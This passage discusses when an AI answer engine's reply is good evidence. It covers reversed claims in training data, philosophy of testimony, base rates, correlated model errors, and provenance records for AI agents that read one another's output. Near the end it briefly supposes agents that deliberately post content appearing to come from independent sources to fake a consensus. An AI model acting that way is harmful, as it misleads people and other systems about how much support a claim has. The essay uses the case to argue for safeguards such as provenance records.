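| Treatment | Weight of the correct claim | Weight of the wrong claim | Wrong share |
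|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| Remove the copies | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Remove the copies and count the manual five times | 5 | 1 | 17% |

The example shows why copies matter and why removing them may not be enough. Its percentages don't predict a model's error rate, because a model doesn't simply repeat claims in proportion to their weight. Giving a trusted source extra weight also does harm if that source has the error.

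Filtering works best on errors that a program can recognize, such as "vegetative electron microscopy", so it does little against reversed sentences. Filtering out AI-written pages would remove some reversed sentences, but detectors miss many of those pages.

Recording where training data came from helps people find the cause of an error, though it doesn't prevent the error. OpenAI's disclosure about GPT-3, for example, helped people find the cause of the microscopy phrase. A developer with full records could find other pages from the same faulty scan and remove them before training the next model.

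Even perfect training data wouldn't eliminate errors. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That figure depends on each question having many possible wrong answers, so it doesn't apply to yes-or-no questions, which have only one. But a model still has little to learn from when its training data rarely mentions a fact about one make of disk array.

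Removing duplicates from training data can cause reversals. Two long passages that differ only by a "not" contain almost the same words, so a program that deletes near-copies could treat them as the same text. If the manuals for two versions of a drive differ only in whether the drive is hot-swappable, the program might delete one of them. A model trained on the remaining manual could then give owners of the other version the opposite of the correct answer. To avoid this, the program should compare negations, numbers and version names before it deletes anything.

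## When an answer engine's word is good evidence

Better training and checking lower an engine's error rate, but a reader still has to decide whether to believe a particular answer. Philosophers study a similar decision in their work on testimony, which means learning something because someone else states it. Most of what people know about medicine, law or the inside of a hard drive comes from testimony.

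### Relying on other people's evidence

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) notes that nobody has time to collect the evidence for everything they believe. A person can believe that smoking causes lung cancer without reading any studies. Hardwig argues that this is rational if the person has good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons to believe it. People who insisted on working everything out for themselves would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs.

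An answer engine's word is good evidence only if the chain of sources behind it ends with someone who has the evidence. When a technician asks whether a drive is hot-swappable, the chain runs from the engine to a web page, perhaps to a data sheet, and finally to the engineers who tested the drive. The engine did no testing itself, and if it drops a "not", the technician believes the opposite of what the engineers found, however careful their tests were.

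Some philosophers doubt that a chatbot's answer counts as testimony. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, points out that we trust witnesses because we take them to be competent and sincere, and argues that chatbots can be neither because they have no beliefs. In Magnus's view, they model only language, not the world it describes. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis, instead recommends treating AI, where appropriate, as if it were a human testifier. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the debate over whether models have humanlike capacities or only match shallow patterns as unsettled.

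A reader doesn't have to settle this debate. A thermometer has no beliefs either, but its reading is good evidence because it usually matches the temperature.

### Judging a source without being an expert

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between two experts who disagree. Each has a rough equivalent for answer engines.

| Evidence about an expert | Equivalent for an answer engine |
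|---|---|
| The expert's arguments | The explanation in the answer |
| Agreement from other experts | The same answer from another engine or page |
| Ratings and credentials | Published audits |
| Interests and biases | The interests of the company and of the sites it cites |
| Track record | How often earlier answers turned out to be right |

Goldman warns that a quick, smooth reply is a poor sign of expertise, since a skilled debater can give one without knowing much. The warning applies even more to answer engines, which write fluently about everything. A novice can often discover a source's interests more easily than its expertise. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If an engine summarizes such a report without naming the sponsor, the reader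 loses this clue.

Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence. A novice seems unable to judge whether past answers were right, but some questions become easier to answer with time. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. A technician could similarly record an engine's answer about each drive and later check it against the manual. But companies keep changing their chatbots, as Magnus points out, so the record goes out of date. The record would also count any reversal the technician missed as a success.

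Testing an engine on a familiar subject can mislead too. Magnus found that ChatGPT 3.5 could answer well about inductive risk, a much-discussed idea in the philosophy of science, and then badly about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a related idea that only a handful of papers mention by that name. That model is old and had no web search, but an engine that searches the web has the same weakness when few pages cover a subject. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* presents a more pessimistic view than Goldman's and questions whether such strategies reliably lead novices to better judgments.

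Miller and Record argue in *Justified Belief in a Digital Age* (2013) that readers are responsible for the checks they can practicably make. If those checks aren't enough, readers should suspend judgment or believe only that the claim is true "according to" the source. In one example, two people searched Google for "BP" during the company's 2010 oil spill, and one saw news while the other saw investment information. Neither could inspect Google's ranking, but both could have looked at a newspaper. By this standard, a technician who has a link to the manual should open it before pulling a drive.

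### "It's right 90% of the time"

Many people would defend their trust in an engine with a simple argument: "This engine is right about 90% of the time, so I may believe this answer." Written out in full, it has five premises:

- The engine answered 90% of the questions in a fair test correctly.
- It does equally well on questions like this one.
- Before asking, the reader had no reason to expect one answer more than another.
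- Nothing about the answer suggests that it is one of the wrong ones.
- A 10% chance of error is acceptable for what the reader plans to do.

The audits make the test result realistic for some engines and questions. The other premises often fail.

An engine's overall accuracy can hide a weakness on one type of question. Suppose a test has 900 questions about names and dates and 100 about whether something is allowed under certain conditions. An engine that gets 837 of the first group right (93%) and 63 of the second (63%) scores 90% overall. Whether a drive is hot-swappable is a question of the second type, so 63% is a better estimate than 90% of the chance that the engine answers it correctly.

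It is hard to say how narrow the comparison should be. The engine might do better on drives than on other hardware, but worse on one manufacturer's drives. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman raise this difficulty for the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, because the theory has to specify which process counts. Statisticians face a similar problem when they estimate a single probability. Roth and Tolbert (2025) call it the traditional reference class problem in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*.

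If the comparison includes only the question at hand, the engine's rate is either 0% or 100%, and the reader can't know which without knowing the answer. A rate for a well-defined type of question is still useful, so Magnus goes too far in concluding that a single percentage makes no sense for chatbots. A sensible rule is to use the narrowest type that has enough test questions, because even a score of 63 out of 100 has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

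How far to trust an answer also depends on what the reader already knows. Suppose technicians ask an engine whether each of 1,000 drives is hot-swappable. Only 50 are, and the engine is right 90% of the time for both kinds. It gives 45 correct "yes" answers and 95 wrong ones, so a "yes" is right only 32% of the time. A "no" is right 855 times out of 860, or 99%. A surprising answer therefore needs more checking than an expected one from the same engine.

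If an engine is right 90% of the time, the answers a reader accepts can be right more often than that, provided the wrong ones look wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and a reader rejects 80 of those. Of the 920 answers left, 98% are right. If the reader rejects only 10 of the wrong answers, the figure is 91%. Magnus could tell that one answer about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis was bad because ChatGPT credited it to James, Popper and Lewis. If ChatGPT had given the right names but reversed the thesis, the names would not have revealed the error. Reversals keep the expected subject and vocabulary, so an engine whose errors are mostly reversals is more dangerous than an equally accurate one whose errors are obvious.

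How reliable an answer needs to be depends on how much harm an error would do. In the hard drive example, pulling the drive without a shutdown makes sense only if the chance that it is hot-swappable is above 98%, so a "yes" from an engine that is right 90% of the time isn't enough without confirmation from the manual. The same engine would be reliable enough for looking up a film's release year.

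Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that assessing the reliability of beliefs based on computer results requires considering the people involved and the ethical stakes. They add that when results are meant to guide action, institutions typically need to divide up the work of justifying them. For example, a hospital might have a pharmacist check an engine's answers about drug doses so that each nurse doesn't have to.

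### True answers with bad citations

Goldman imagines a listener with closed eyes who hears someone describe the passing cars. The listener has some reason to believe the description, but loses that reason after opening their eyes and seeing that the speaker is blindfolded, even though the description could still be right.

A reader who opens a citation and finds nothing about the claim is in a similar position, except that the engine's track record is still some evidence for the claim. Suppose an engine gives 1,000 answers. Of the 600 with a supporting citation, 570 are right, and of the 400 without one, 330 are right. The engine is right 90% of the time overall, but 95% of the time with a supporting citation and about 83% without one. Finding that a citation doesn't support the claim should therefore lower the reader's confidence from 90% to about 83%. These figures are invented, and the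 real gap could be larger or smaller.

The reader also can't check for conditions. If the answer is "yes, the drive is hot-swappable" and the linked page is about something else, a technician can't find out from it whether one model is an exception. Anyone who repeats the answer with its link also passes on a citation that doesn't support it.

### When two engines agree

A reader who doubts one engine may ask another. Suppose yes and no are equally likely to be the right answer to a question, and two engines are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Both are right 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). They therefore agree 82% of the time, and when they do, they are right in 81 of 82 cases, or 98.8%. When they disagree, either answer is equally likely to be right.

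Now suppose both engines repeat the same page, including its errors. They always agree, and they are right 90% of the time, so the second answer adds no evidence. In practice, the engines may share a source for only some questions.

| How often the second engine shares the first one's source and errors | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|
| Never | 98.8% |
| 20% of the time | 96.7% |
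| 50% of the time | 94.0% |
| 80% of the time | 91.5% |
| Always | 90.0% |

Goldman makes the same point about a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A second source, Y, that agrees with a first source, X, on a claim H is additional evidence only if

P(Y agrees | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes H, and H is false)

For the independent engines, these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. For the engines that repeat one page, both are 1.

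In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that the principle behind Goldman's argument isn't true in general and that the formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. The objection doesn't affect the single-page example, where the two probabilities are equal by definition. But a source that relies on another can still add evidence. Goldman accepts this for someone who hears an expert's reasons, looks for objections and then agrees. An engine that compares ten pages and rejects the nine worst does something similar.

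Agreement between two answer engines is weaker evidence on yes-or-no questions, because if both are wrong, they give the same answer. If a question had ten equally likely wrong answers, two independent engines that were each right 90% of the time would agree on a wrong answer only 0.1% of the time, and an answer they agreed on would be right 99.9% of the time.

Tests suggest that language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors, so better engines may be less useful for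 checking each other. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports signs that OpenAI and Anthropic models share confident errors, but one of its main comparisons had only 12 such errors and wasn't statistically significant.

Web search could make engines more independent by giving them different pages. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites a comparison of 11,500 queries in which Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini used sources that overlapped little, with an average Jaccard index below 0.2. But *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that engines rely on a small, shared set of sources for niche subjects, where a reader most needs a second opinion. Different links don't guarantee independence either, because two pages may have copied the same data sheet.

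Asking one engine repeatedly gives even weaker evidence. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) proposes a series of tests for deciding when to rely on a model's recommendation. The first checks whether the model keeps the same preference when the prompt is repeated. This test can expose an unstable answer, but an engine that always retrieves a list without its heading would pass even if its answer was wrong.

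The best second source is an independent one, such as the manual or a colleague who has removed the same drive. Magnus asks why anyone who consults traditional sources would bother with a chatbot. One reason is that an engine can find the right page of a long manual in seconds, and the reader can then rely on the manual.

### The case for and against one shared answer

If millions of people ask the same engine, its effect on what a society believes may differ from its effect on each reader. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) present both a hopeful and a worrying view. They work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, and Google runs the largest of these engines.

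On the hopeful view, AI can be an "epistemic backstop" that warns people about deception and faulty reasoning. It can also help someone who is talking to a doctor, lawyer or broker by explaining jargon, looking for conflicts of interest and suggesting questions. Hardwig's argument supports this view, since deferring to a better-informed source is more rational than relying on one's own poor judgment. So does NPR's propaganda test, in which chatbots did better than search results. Answer engines may also draw on a wider range of sources than people do. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that fewer than half of the links in AI Overviews were among the top ten ordinary results.

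People who depend on similar systems may come to gather information, frame problems and weigh evidence in similar ways. Marchal and colleagues call this "epistemic homogenization", and cite Kleinberg and Raghavan, and Messeri and Crockett, on the danger of such monocultures. According to *Synthetic Sources?*, the 25 most-cited sites received only 16% to 32% of each engine's citations, but an engine still turns those varied sources into one text, so citing many sites doesn't remove the danger.

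Relying on the same answer engine can make a group less accurate even when it makes each member more accurate. Suppose five colleagues research a yes-or-no question separately, and each has an independent 80% chance of being right. If they compare notes and go with the majority, they are right 94% of the time. If they all ask an engine that is right 90% of the time, they are right only 90% of the time, and nobody disagrees when the engine is wrong.

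That result depends on the colleagues comparing answers and making independent errors. If they never compare answers, the engine raises their average accuracy from 80% to 90%. If they would all have clicked the same top search result, their errors would have been largely shared even without the engine.

To test which view is closer to the truth, researchers could randomly assign groups to use one engine, several engines or ordinary search, and ask them technical questions. They would measure how often individuals were right, how often a whole group made the same mistake, and how much discussion helped. Groups with one engine would still do best after discussion if the hopeful view is right, but groups with varied sources would overtake them if the worrying view is right. Some effects would need longer studies, since Marchal and colleagues expect that a loss of reasoning skills could take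 years to appear.

Current evidence favors the hopeful view of answer engines for people who would otherwise read one search result on a well-covered subject. The worrying view is stronger for obscure technical questions and for teams whose safety depends on one person catching another's mistake. Such a team can keep most of the benefit if one member uses the engine and another reads the manual directly.

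### AI systems as readers

More and more of an engine's readers may be other AI systems. A deep research agent might ask a chatbot about a drive and put the reply in a report, which another agent then summarizes. If each of five steps independently has a 3% chance of reversing the claim, the final version is the right way around only about 87% of the time, including cases where reversals cancel out.

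Marchal and colleagues describe a worse case. An agent writing a report on market sentiment picks up a fictional social media story about a company's coming collapse. It reports the story as news, and other systems absorb and spread it. An agent that counted these reports would see many sources, although there was only one. Agents could also create a false consensus deliberately, by posting content that appears to come from independent sources.

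*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) distinguishes verification from testimony. An agent can verify a mathematical proof by inspecting its steps, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof. It can also test a program by running it, redo a calculation, or compare an answer with the cited page. But it can't tell from the text of a medical answer whether anyone carried out the trial the answer describes. It has to take such claims as testimony, so the source's expertise and motives matter. Most of the claims AI systems encounter are testimony.

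An agent can judge another agent's claim better if it has records of where the claim came from. Marchal and colleagues propose that when one agent questions another, both sides' software should log the exact question, its purpose and the identity of the agent asking. The reply would carry a digital signature and a summary of how the second agent produced it. Each agent would also have credentials showing its developer, model version and main training data. If two trustworthy agents gave conflicting answers, a third could compare their logs.

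To catch reversals and double counting, an agent would need some further details:

| Record | What a reading agent could check |
|---|---|
| The exact question | Whether it was slanted or left out a condition |
| The source passage with its heading | Whether the answer kept every "not" and exception |
| A dated copy of the page | Whether the page has changed since |
| The original source of the claim | Whether two agreeing answers are really one |
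| The model version | Which audit results apply |

The search software should make these records automatically wherever possible, because a model's own account of how it reached an answer may be a rationalization, as Marchal and colleagues acknowledge. A log of the retrieved passages records what the model was given, though not which passage it used.

A signature proves who sent a claim and that nobody altered it on the way, but a reversed claim can carry a valid signature. Detailed records also put privacy at risk, because a log of who asked what, and on whose behalf, could be used for surveillance. For most technical questions, an agent could detect a reversal from the passage, its date and its original source, without the asker's identity.
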